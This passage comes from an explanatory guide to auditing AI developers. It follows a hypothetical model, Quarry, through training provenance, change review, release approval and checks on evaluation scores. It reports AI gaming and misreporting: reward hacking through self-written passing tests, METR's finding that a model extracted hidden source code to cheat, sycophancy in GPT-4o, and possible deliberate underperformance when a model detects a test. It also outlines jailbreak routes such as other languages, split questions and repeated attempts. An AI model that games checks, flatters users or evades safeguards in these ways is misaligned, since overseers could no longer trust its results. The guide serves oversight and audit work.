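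2. The auditor looks up that checkpoint in the register and verifies its digital signature.
3. The register gives the training run. The auditor checks that the run's log includes the moment it saved this checkpoint, along with every restart and change of settings.
4. From the log, the auditor gets the version of the training code and configuration, and checks the approvals for every change since the previous release.
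5. The log also identifies the data manifest, which is the list of files used in training. The auditor recomputes the hashes for a sample of those files.
6. Last come the authorisation for the run, the test reports and the release memo. All the documents about the finished model should give the same checkpoint hash.

Suppose the release memo names checkpoint 118, but the copy on the servers came from checkpoint 121, which the same run saved three days later. Each document looks fine by itself. The engineer who made the switch may have had a good reason, such as better answers in French. But the specialists tested checkpoint 118, so Marlstone's statement that they tested the released checkpoint is false. Marlstone would have to repeat the tests on 121 or put 118 on the servers.

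A trace covers only one server, and others may still hold an old version, so the auditor should ask Marlstone to compare the hashes on all its servers, which it can do automatically. The trace also depends on Marlstone keeping its records. If Marlstone deletes training logs after 90 days, the auditor can't replace them by asking engineers what they remember.

Emett and colleagues recommend a similar record, which they call an AI "bill of materials", for high-impact uses of AI. It holds the details needed for a later investigation, such as the model version, its parameters and logs of prompts and outputs. A developer needs a longer version that goes back to the training data.

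### What a signature proves

A hash alone is weak protection against a dishonest insider, because anyone who can edit both the checkpoint store and the register can replace a file and its hash. A digital signature makes this harder, since it requires a private key that the insider may not have. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signer approved these exact files.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing AI models. The signing program lists every file in a bundle with its hash and signs the whole list. A bundle can hold weights, configuration files and datasets, and nobody can swap one of them without invalidating the signature. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, considers signing especially important because the team that trains a model usually isn't the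 team that deploys it. According to HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it.

The check covers the signer's identity as well as the files. With the tool in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a user names the person or organisation believed to have signed the model, and the tool confirms or rejects it. An auditor would want to know who or what holds Marlstone's key. If a program signs every checkpoint automatically, the signature on Quarry proves that the program ran, but a person may never have looked at the model.

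A valid signature also doesn't link a model to its training run. Maruseac and colleagues planned to add details such as training data sources and hardware later. For the history of a file, software engineers use provenance, a record of who built it, by what process and from what inputs. SLSA's *Build*, part of a standard called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades how far a user can trust such a record:

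- At level 1, the record exists. It can catch honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the code, but it is trivial to forge.
- At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. This prevents tampering after the build and deters employees who would risk their jobs by evading the check.
- At level 3, the service also isolates each build and keeps the signing key away from the steps that users control. This protects against tampering during the build, including by insiders.

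Version 1.2 of SLSA adds a separate set of levels for source code, which cover its history and provenance. That helps with the code behind Quarry, but SLSA was designed for software packages. A software build might take minutes without anyone intervening, whereas Quarry's training took months, and engineers restarted it and adjusted settings along the way. Marlstone could still aim for the equivalent of level 3 if the training service records every adjustment as an input and engineers have no other way to make one.

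The Cloud Security Alliance expects developers to verify a model's signature whenever the model changes hands or a program loads it from storage. The auditor can test this check by changing one byte in a signed dummy model and asking an engineer to load it onto a test server. The server should reject the altered file.

These checks establish only a model's identity and origin. If Marlstone had trained Quarry with a reward for flattering its users, the signature would still be valid and the provenance records could still be complete and accurate.

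### Why training the model again wouldn't settle it

In principle, an auditor could check the whole chain by retraining Quarry from the recorded inputs and comparing hashes. This would be very expensive, and the new weights would probably differ even if every record were correct.

One reason is that computers round these numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result. With four significant digits, 1,000 plus 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. A training run makes enormous numbers of such additions across thousands of chips, and the order can depend on which chip finishes first. The differences start out tiny but can grow, because each correction to the weights affects the next.

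Numerical precision also affects finished models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault in which some steps ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit. The steps gave different results for the most probable next word, and the most probable word was sometimes dropped.

Other differences come from random choices, new software versions and hardware failures that force a restart. Reinforcement learning adds more variation, because the model samples its own attempts and later training depends on them. Developers can remove much of this variation by fixing the random numbers and the order of operations, which usually slows training, but they also need matching hardware and software.

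A mismatch after retraining is therefore weak evidence of misconduct. A test that takes less compute is to restart from a saved checkpoint, replay a few hundred steps and check whether the resulting weights are close to the next saved copy. Someone would have to establish how large a difference to allow, and a small edit to a grader might well change the weights by less than that. For now the auditor mostly has to rely on records that Marlstone's systems made at the time.

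### 2,400 changes and a sample of 60

Marlstone made 2,400 changes between its previous release and Quarry. A database query can check all the recorded approvals. To find out whether the approvers read what they approved, the auditor draws 60 changes at random, reads the comments and test results, and asks some approvers to explain the changes. A change counts as unreviewed if the auditor finds no sign that anyone examined it.

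If all 60 pass, the earlier formula gives an upper limit of about 117 unreviewed out of the 2,400, at 95% confidence. If one fails, the limit rises to about 184.

The auditor should also find out why the change failed. For example, if the approver was covering for two colleagues that week and approved everything without reviewing it, the auditor would read all the approvals from that week, which could be far more informative than another random sample.

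The 2,400 changes also differ in importance. Customers will complain about an error in the billing page, but an error in a reward function affects what Quarry learns and may produce no complaint or error message. Say a grader gives full marks for code that passes its tests, and an engineer accidentally lets Quarry supply the tests. Quarry can then earn full marks by writing tests that always pass. The training program will reinforce this trick every time it works, possibly over millions of attempts. Correcting the grader afterwards doesn't remove what Quarry has learned, so Marlstone would have to train it further or go back to an earlier checkpoint.

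One unreviewed change to a reward function can matter more than fifty unreviewed changes to the billing page. The billing changes still deserve attention, because they suggest that staff ignore the review rule and may skip reviews elsewhere too.

A random sample is also likely to miss most of the important changes. If 45 of the 2,400 affect graders or rewards, a sample of 60 will include about one of them on average and has a 32% chance of including none. The auditor should read all 45. Testing every item makes sense when there are few items, one bad item could alter the released model or hide evidence, and later tests might not reveal the damage. At Marlstone, the auditor would also test every change to classifier thresholds, system prompts, and evaluation and logging code, as well as every emergency fix and release decision.

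If this comes to 160 items, one person could read them in four weeks at an hour each. The auditor can still sample 60 of the 2,240 less critical changes, and if all 60 pass, up to about 109 of the 2,240 could be unreviewed. At least one reader of the 160 needs to understand training, because an accountant could confirm that two people discussed the grader without noticing that both had missed the trick.

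### Three changes that went wrong

Three companies have published accounts of changes that made their own models behave badly. The accounts differ considerably in how much they explain.

#### Grok's system prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about something else. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes a statement in which xAI called the change unauthorised and a violation of internal policy.

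xAI had a review process for prompts, but the person got round it, as IT-Online reported. A sample of reviewed prompt changes could have come out perfectly clean, because this one had skipped the review. The auditor would need to start from the live prompt and look for its approval. Comparing the live text with the latest approved version every few minutes would have caught the edit quickly.

Before May, an auditor might have prevented the incident by asking who could edit the live prompt directly and having an employee try a harmless edit. The auditor would have had reason to check this because xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for another controversy in February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Testing any fixes from February should have been a high priority.

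xAI promised three remedies: extra checks so that employees can't change the prompt without review, a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, and publication of Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The extra checks matter most because they should stop the edit before users see it. Publication is useful only if the published prompt is the one in use, which outsiders can't confirm. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that xAI didn't explain how the person had got such extensive access. Without that explanation, it is hard to judge whether the new checks close the right gap.

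#### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's problem was different because its change went through the normal review. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

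According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is a good reason to test the combined update even after testing each change.

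The update looked good in the standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the measurements over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

An audit of whether staff followed the process would probably have found nothing wrong, but an audit of the process's design would have had a better chance of finding the problem. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests before deployment tracked it. An auditor could have found that gap by comparing the Model Spec with the list of tests. It is much less certain that OpenAI would have acted on the finding, since the auditor would presumably have listed many other untested behaviours, and staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy.

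OpenAI withdrew the update and began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process. It also committed to treating behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good. It had previously used tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It planned an optional early testing phase for some updates and promised to announce even subtle ones.

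#### Anthropic's serving faults

Anthropic's postmortem describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. All three were in the infrastructure, so the hashes of Claude's weights would presumably have matched throughout.

The first fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, but after a routine load-balancing change, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. In another fault, an incorrect setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

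The third fault had the longest history, starting in December 2024, when engineers added a workaround for the missing-word problem. In August they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in a fast method for finding the most probable words. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

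An auditor reading the change records might have asked for a test of what happened without the workaround, but an ordinary test could easily have passed. The scale of the routing error shows the difficulty. Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of a set of questions correctly and only 40% when a request goes to the wrong server (both numbers are invented). With 0.8% of requests misdirected, the average score falls by

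$$0.008 \times (80 - 40) \approx 0.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

On a test of 500 questions, chance typically moves the score by about 1.8 points, so nobody would notice a smaller fall. At 16%, the score falls by 6.4 points, which is fairly easy to see if the test questions are routed the same way as customers' requests.

The auditor could have tested detection instead. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests introducing artificial faults to see whether monitoring picks them up. With Anthropic's agreement, an auditor might have degraded a small share of test traffic and measured how long monitoring took to raise an alert. That would probably have shown that Anthropic relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, a weakness it later acknowledged.

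Anthropic reversed the faulty changes and corrected the routing. It switched to an exact method for finding the most probable words, added a test for unexpected characters and developed more sensitive evaluations. It said it would run evaluations continuously on the live service. Its privacy controls had slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations, so it planned to build better tools for studying complaints without weakening those controls.

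### Approving a release

Marlstone's release committee voted to release Quarry on 25 September. Signed minutes prove that the vote happened, but the auditor also needs to know whether the right people voted and what they had read.

#### Who approves

The committee's rules should specify who can vote, how many members must attend and whether one member can stop a release. The auditor checks the attendance on 25 September against these rules, and confirms that nobody approved a model they had built or evaluated. The Cloud Security Alliance expects approval from research and product leads, governance boards, and the security, legal and safety teams. With that many signatures, each person may assume that someone else has checked the difficult part. Marlstone can reduce this problem by recording what each person approves. For example, the head of security might sign off on access to the weights,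 and the head of safety on the biology results.

It is harder to test whether the committee can refuse a release in practice. If it approved all 12 candidates last year, the candidates may have been good or the vote may have been a formality. The auditor can look for releases that the committee delayed or sent back for more tests, and for launch dates that the company announced before the vote.

#### The evidence

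The auditor should get the version of the evidence file that committee members had at the meeting, because staff may have added to it later. The file should identify the checkpoint by its hash, list the changes since the last release and give every result next to its threshold, including results from runs that staff discarded. The evaluators on the audit team should check separately whether those results are accurate. The file should also list known gaps. If a Marlstone policy says that Quarry shouldn't flatter users and nobody tested whether it does, the committee needs to know before it votes.

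#### Dissent

OpenAI's testers had a vague but correct concern, which a summary of scores would have hidden. Suppose 11 people tried Quarry and two wrote that it agreed with them too readily. If the committee saw only the average rating of 4.3 out of 5, it would have the authority to approve Quarry but would not know about those two comments, which it needed for its decision.

The auditor can compare the testers' original notes with the evidence file to check that it includes each concern. A good record has the objection in the tester's own words, the reply and the name of whoever decided. If the committee reads an objection and overrules it with reasons, it has followed the control, even if its decision later turns out to be wrong. If a whole year's minutes contain no objections, the auditor should talk to the testers in private.

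OpenAI's promise to block launches based on testers' judgement would be difficult to audit because nobody has defined how serious a concern must be to justify blocking one. Marlstone could adopt a narrower rule that an auditor can test: any tester can delay a release for 48 hours and get a written answer.

#### Emergency changes and rollback

Sometimes waiting for the committee would do more harm than making a quick change. Late on the Sunday after the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, and it began restoring the old model the next day. A developer needs a way to make urgent changes at any hour, but someone could use the same process to avoid review when a change isn't urgent.

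Marlstone might let one named manager on duty approve an emergency fix, as long as staff record it within an hour, a second person reviews it the next working day, and it expires after a week unless the committee renews it. Marlstone had seven such fixes before Quarry's release, and the auditor should examine all of them. The auditor also compares the list with incident reports and monitoring alerts, as the Cloud Security Alliance recommends. If the incident reports mention nine emergency fixes, two are missing from the list. Seven emergency fixes out of 2,400 changes is believable, but 300 would suggest that staff use the emergency route because it is faster.

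The release approval should also name the version Marlstone will return to if something goes wrong. The auditor checks that this version still exists, that it works with the current safeguards and that staff have practised restoring it. OpenAI's full rollback took about 24 hours because the company had to keep the service stable. Marlstone's committee should know how long its own rollback would take before it votes, since customers will keep using the faulty model until it finishes. A developer that publishes its weights can't rely on a rollback, because it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

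## Checking the evaluation results behind a claim

Marlstone's measurement claim rests on one score. The testable version of the claim is that Quarry's released checkpoint answered 30% of 200 laboratory questions correctly at the first attempt, with its safeguards off and no tools. The release committee had set the threshold at 50% on 1 June 2026. Marlstone's own staff ran the test, marked the answers and kept the records, so the auditor can't accept the number without checking it.

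A list of test runs can be accurate and still mislead if someone left off the worst result. Financial auditors have the same problem with every list a client gives them. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, requires an auditor who uses a company's information to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the controls that keep it that way. The auditor must also judge whether the information is detailed enough.

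The PCAOB also expects evidence to be both reliable and relevant. The auditor can test reliability by checking records to see whether Quarry got 60 questions right. But even perfect records wouldn't establish relevance, which depends on whether those answers indicate anything about biological weapons.

### The tested model and its safeguards

The trace of Quarry's weights showed that the specialists had tested checkpoint 118, while customers were getting a compressed copy of checkpoint 121. Suppose Marlstone repeats the laboratory test in October on the copy its servers run, and Quarry gets 62 questions right, or 31%. That is reassuringly close to the earlier score. But the committee voted without a score for the model it released, so the claim should give October as the date of the test.

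The claim that safeguards were off also needs checking. Marlstone switched off the classifiers, but Quarry had also been trained to decline some requests, and it refused 24 of the 200 questions. The grader marked each refusal wrong. Quarry may well have been able to answer some of those questions correctly, and a determined user might find a way to get those answers. If it had answered all 24 correctly, the score would have been 86 out of 200, or 43%.

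Marlstone could replace this guess with a measurement by testing a "helpful-only" version of Quarry, which also answers harmful requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of outside experts who used such a model to try out their own biological scenarios.

A claim about the safeguards themselves instead needs a test run with the same classifiers and thresholds that customers get. If Quarry scored 3% with its classifiers on, that would be evidence about the classifiers but would reveal little about how Quarry would score without them.

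### Every run, including the discarded ones

The auditor starts from the job logs of the computers that run Quarry, rather than the evaluation team's results folder, because the folder won't include a run that someone deleted. The auditor then asks for the result of every job that used the laboratory questions. For example, the logs might show four runs in August when the committee's evidence file contains only one.

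| Run | Settings | Score | Marlstone's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | No tools | 24 of the first 70 (34%) | The server crashed |
| 6 August | No tools | 60 of 200 (30%) | This is the reported run |
| 7 August | No tools | 65 of 200 (32.5%) | It duplicated the reported run |
| 20 August | Web search and five times the computing budget | 94 of 200 (47%) | It was exploratory |

The first explanation is believable, since the server's error log confirms the crash and the partial score is close to the others. The duplicate should have been in the file, but it changes little. The omission of the 20 August run is much more serious, because that run scored within three points of the threshold.

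Choosing among identical runs does the most damage near a threshold. Take a model whose true success rate is 52%, just above Marlstone's limit. By chance, a single run of 200 questions would score below 50% about 26% of the time. If the developer ran the test five times and reported only the lowest score, the probability of a result below 50% would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.26)^5 \approx 0.78$$

A model that should fail would then usually pass, and the reported score would be accurate. This can't explain Quarry's 30%, which is too far from the threshold for luck to matter much.

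### Rules fixed before the score

The auditor next checks that the threshold, the questions and the marking rules existed before the first run. The auditor can use the document system's history to confirm that nobody edited them after 1 June. A developer that settles its marking rules after seeing the answers can often get the result it prefers without changing the answers.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an estimate can depend on one rule, in this case how METR treats attempts in which the model cheats. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one software task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

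| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. A standard rule protects METR from the suspicion that it picked a convenient number, but doesn't show whether Sol could have solved the tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated doesn't help much either, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

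METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That is a reasonable judgement for a research group, but an auditor who wanted to rely on it would have to test OpenAI's scores as well, since they too came from the company.

### Checking the marks

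A grader can be wrong even when everyone follows the rules. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, gives a model a bug report and the code of a real open-source project. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI built this set of 500 problems in 2024 from an older benchmark and had three engineers review each candidate.

The review missed a lot. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, of two main kinds:

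- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded details that a correct fix didn't need. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the bug report.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description had not mentioned.

The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved every other problem but none of these would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the gap between that score and 100% was due to the benchmark rather than the models.

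The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI picked the ones its o3 model had trouble with. PCAOB rules likewise bar auditors from projecting results from hand-picked items to the whole. The selection also made it hard to find tests that accepted wrong answers, because o3 would usually have passed them and those problems would not have been among the 138.

OpenAI also found errors in the other direction. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in at least one its reasoning drew on release notes it had apparently seen in training. Every model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. An auditor who only added up the passes would have confirmed each published score without noticing any of this.

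OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI noted that leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's audit found roughly 30% of the tasks flawed, and the company withdrew its endorsement.

An overly strict grader makes a model look less capable, which is unfair to the model on a programming benchmark but makes it look safer than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge. At Marlstone, the auditor asks two outside biologists to re-mark Quarry's October answers without seeing the original marks. Suppose they accept 12 answers that the grader had rejected and reject 2 that it had accepted. The number of correct answers rises from 62 to 72, or 36% of the total. Marlstone should publish both scores, because the first follows the rules it set beforehand and the second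 is probably more accurate.

### Running the test again

If the auditor adds up the saved marks, which the PCAOB calls recalculation, the total should be exactly 62. Reperformance means carrying out the procedure again, which here requires new answers from Quarry. Those answers will differ a little because the model's output is partly random.

An outsider who reran only 50 randomly chosen questions would learn little. If Quarry's true rate is 31%, chance alone could put the result between about 18% and 44%. With all 200 questions, the range narrows to about 25% to 37%. The laboratory test is cheap to run, so the outsider should repeat all of it and agree with Marlstone beforehand on how large a difference would need explaining. If the original grader marks 66 of the rerun's answers right, or 33%, that supports the October score.

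*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes how the group's members use reruns. Outside assessors sometimes repeat a whole set of tests, but more often they repeat only those with results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The assessors find errors in the original code, hidden biases in scoring methods, and models whose answers vary with small changes in the prompt.

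The Forum also says that assessors need a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and marking rules, which are often hard to get. It adds that some tests depend on company secrets or on infrastructure that the developer can't safely share.

When rerunning an evaluation is impractical, an outsider can review the method. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained it towards dangerous tasks to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the big developers could repeat that work, so OpenAI had outside assessors review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed its process in response and recorded which recommendations it had adopted. The Forum warns that such a review can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test.

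The PCAOB also says that more evidence of the same kind can't make up for poor quality. A hundred successful reruns of a badly designed test therefore wouldn't make up for the design.

### Accurate scores from different set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the private games in September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%. The main difference between the two results was the harness, the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory.

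ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, measured Astra's score at 62.7% with its Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The score was 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensing long conversations. The harness affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. With OpenAI's features and the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7%, well above its best result in the Standard harness.

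In ARC Prize's view, the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the other measures how well a model does with the help its developer designed for it. Readers soon mixed them up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widespread comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison.

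An auditor with access to the logs could confirm the 62.7%, 99.9% and 7.8% scores and all three of METR's time horizons, but which number is relevant depends on the claim being checked. To support "Astra plays these games better than Sol", both models must use the same harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. To support "Astra can't do this, even with good tools", Astra must be tested with the strongest set-up anyone could reasonably build, so 62.7% would be badly misleading.

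In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI similarly asks evaluators to report which kind of claim their set-up was meant to test, the harness and budget they used, and the checks they made for cheating and other distortions. An auditor could check the evaluation record against that list, but would still need a specialist to judge whether a particular harness was strong enough.

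### When a test fails to draw out what a model can do

Under-elicitation means that a test fails to draw out an ability the model has. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and had old material condensed instead of deleted. The model's weights were the same in both runs.

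The computing budget has a similar effect. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which a tenfold increase in the budget improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. The price of a successful attack also matters. If an attack succeeds once in 50 attempts and each attempt costs \$20, a success costs about \$1,000 on average, which many criminals could afford.

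A company wants a high score on a puzzle benchmark, so its engineers have good reason to find the settings that help. It wants a low score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and a poor harness for that test doesn't hurt sales. The auditor can therefore use the configuration files to check whether the danger tests used settings at least as generous as those behind the company's advertised scores. This check is easy, and if the settings were less generous, the company would find the difference awkward to justify.

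In Marlstone's 20 August run, checkpoint 118 had web search and five times the computing budget, and it scored 47%, compared with 30% in the reported run. Marlstone didn't try a larger budget, so nobody knows whether the score would have kept rising. When the two biologists re-mark the 20 August answers, the score rises from 94 (47%) to 104 (52%), which is above the 50% threshold in Marlstone's framework. The framework doesn't specify whether the model may use tools or how much computing it gets, so the auditor can't conclude that Quarry passed or that it failed.

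A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, perhaps by answering less well than it could. Evaluators look for signs of this in the reasoning the model writes out, but that reasoning may be incomplete. An auditor can confirm that evaluators looked for these signs and report what they found, but can't determine from the test records alone how the model will behave after release.

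### Outside opinions on the test itself

Even a well-run test with strong tools can measure the wrong thing. For example, the Frontier Model Forum says a test on disease-causing organisms might measure knowledge of general microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon. Outside experts can check whether the questions cover the steps that would hold an attacker back. They can also review how the developer reasoned from the scores to the decision to release, including whether it treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, a problem the Forum mentions.

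The Forum distinguishes this kind of confirmation from two other jobs. In the first, assessors test the model by methods of their own choosing, which may reveal dangers that the developer's tests can't. In the second, they help the developer design its tests. Both are useful, but an auditor should keep them separate. For example, if a biologist wrote half of Marlstone's questions, someone else should judge whether those questions are good.

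Newer guidance mostly covers how to run and document tests. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), hosted by Singapore's AI safety institute, does not cover interpreting results or testing safeguards and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as only beginning to emerge. An auditor can therefore use existing criteria to check much of a test's documentation, but will find few for deciding whether the test supports a safety claim.

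In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose grading audits partly by how far the auditor relies on what the company provides. They consider the two highest of their four levels not yet technically and organisationally feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The auditor of Quarry can't do that, because someone could have run the questions on a computer whose logs the auditor never saw.

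Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse when their assumptions stop holding. For a score, the auditor would name the model version and withdraw the finding when Marlstone replaces that version. METR (2026) goes further and favours regular risk assessments of a whole company over tests of one model at its public release. That would suit Marlstone, because its staff may use a new model internally for months before any release test.

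### The strongest sentence for Quarry

Marlstone originally claimed that the released model scored below its biological-risk threshold. After these checks, the most it can claim is this:

"In October 2026, after release, the version of Quarry on our servers answered 31% of our 200 laboratory questions correctly at the first attempt, with its classifiers off and no tools. The score rose to 36% when two outside biologists re-marked the answers. Quarry refused 12% of the questions. In August, an earlier checkpoint with web search and a larger computing budget scored 52% on the biologists' marking, and might have scored higher with more computing. Our threshold of 50%, set on 1 June, did not specify tools or a computing budget."

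This wording is much less flattering to Marlstone than the original, and its communications staff will probably want to cut everything after the first 31%. The auditor shouldn't agree, because that would leave out the only result above the threshold. If Marlstone wants a more favorable sentence, it can specify the tools and budget in its framework, with approval from someone outside the release team, and then test the released version under those conditions. It would have to publish that score too, even if it was above 52%.

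## Deciding what the controls show about how the model behaves

Marlstone's remaining claim is that Quarry will not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. Suppose Marlstone has fixed everything the auditor found. It has closed the contractor's account, fully tested the checkpoint on its servers and restricted who may change a grader. Its managers might argue that a model released under such good controls is probably safe. This argument is worth examining because auditors of ordinary software reason in a similar way every year.

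### Testing a payroll rule once

The payroll program has a limit of 168 hours a week. In January the auditor enters 168 hours, which the program accepts, and 169, which it rejects. The auditor also reads the line of code that makes the comparison. For the rest of the year, the auditor tests only the general controls, such as who could change the program and who approved each change. If nobody altered the rule, the auditor can conclude in December that it worked all year, on perhaps 100,000 timesheets the auditor never saw.

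Under AS 2201, the PCAOB permits benchmarking, in which an auditor may rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control, because such controls generally don't break down through human failure. The general controls over program changes, access and computer operations must be effective and under continued testing, and the auditor must verify that the automated control hasn't changed since the earlier test.

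The PCAOB also warns that an automated control may depend on other files. A program that calculates interest needs a correct table of rates, and someone could corrupt the table without touching the program. The auditor eventually has to test the control again, partly because the business may have changed. In the PCAOB's example, a company designs a control for a file that holds only positive amounts. Once staff begin to post credits, which are negative, the control no longer works, even though its code has not changed.

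### Where the inference breaks

The part about unchanged software applies well to a model. Quarry's weights are in effect one large table of parameters, and a single set of hashes covers all of them. If the hashes match, and the serving software and settings are also unchanged, Quarry is the same mathematical function in December as in January. Its answers are partly random, but the probability of each answer to a given prompt stays the same, apart from small numerical effects.

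An auditor can infer from two tests how the payroll program handles every other input, but can't do the same for Quarry. The payroll code treats every number above 168 alike, and the auditor can read the code, so a test of 169 also covers 170 and 5,000. Nobody can read Quarry's weights that way. If Quarry refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium, it may still answer the same request in Welsh, or answer twenty innocent-looking questions that together provide the same information. Good controls preserve Quarry's responses to those requests, including any harmful ones.

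Even in finance, the PCAOB requires auditors to test the figures themselves for every relevant assertion, however reliable the controls look. The equivalent for an AI developer is to test the model.

### How far 10,000 tests go

Suppose Marlstone sends Quarry 10,000 requests for help with a weapon, and Quarry gives no harmful answer. The sampling formula from the start gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of

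$$1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003$$

or 0.03%. The true rate could be zero, but the tests are also compatible with some 300 failures in a million attempts. To bring the limit down to one in a million, Marlstone would need about 3 million tests without a failure. A limit of 0.03% would be excellent for a chatbot that handles refunds. It is less comforting when one success might be enough for a disaster.

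The limit also applies only if the tests are a random sample of the attempts people will really make, which is hard to arrange for a model on sale to the public.

Adversaries are the most obvious reason that test results may not predict how the model behaves in use. An attacker whose request fails will rewrite it, and may publish the version that works. Suppose one strange phrasing gets a harmful answer from Quarry half the time. If none of the 10,000 tests used that phrasing, they will miss the problem, but anyone who copies it from a forum has a 50% chance of success. Persistence alone can also work. If Quarry fails on 0.03% of attempts, a program that makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Marlstone should hire people to attack Quarry before release, but their attempts aren't a random sample, so if they fail, Marlstone learns only that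 these people failed in the time they had.

A model can fail in new uses even when nobody intends harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on one problem for a long time. In a limited internal trial, it failed in ways that the company's existing evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI attributes this partly to the model's persistence, which gave it more opportunities to do something unwanted. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. This resembles the PCAOB's problem with negative amounts, except that nobody could have listed the possible inputs in advance.

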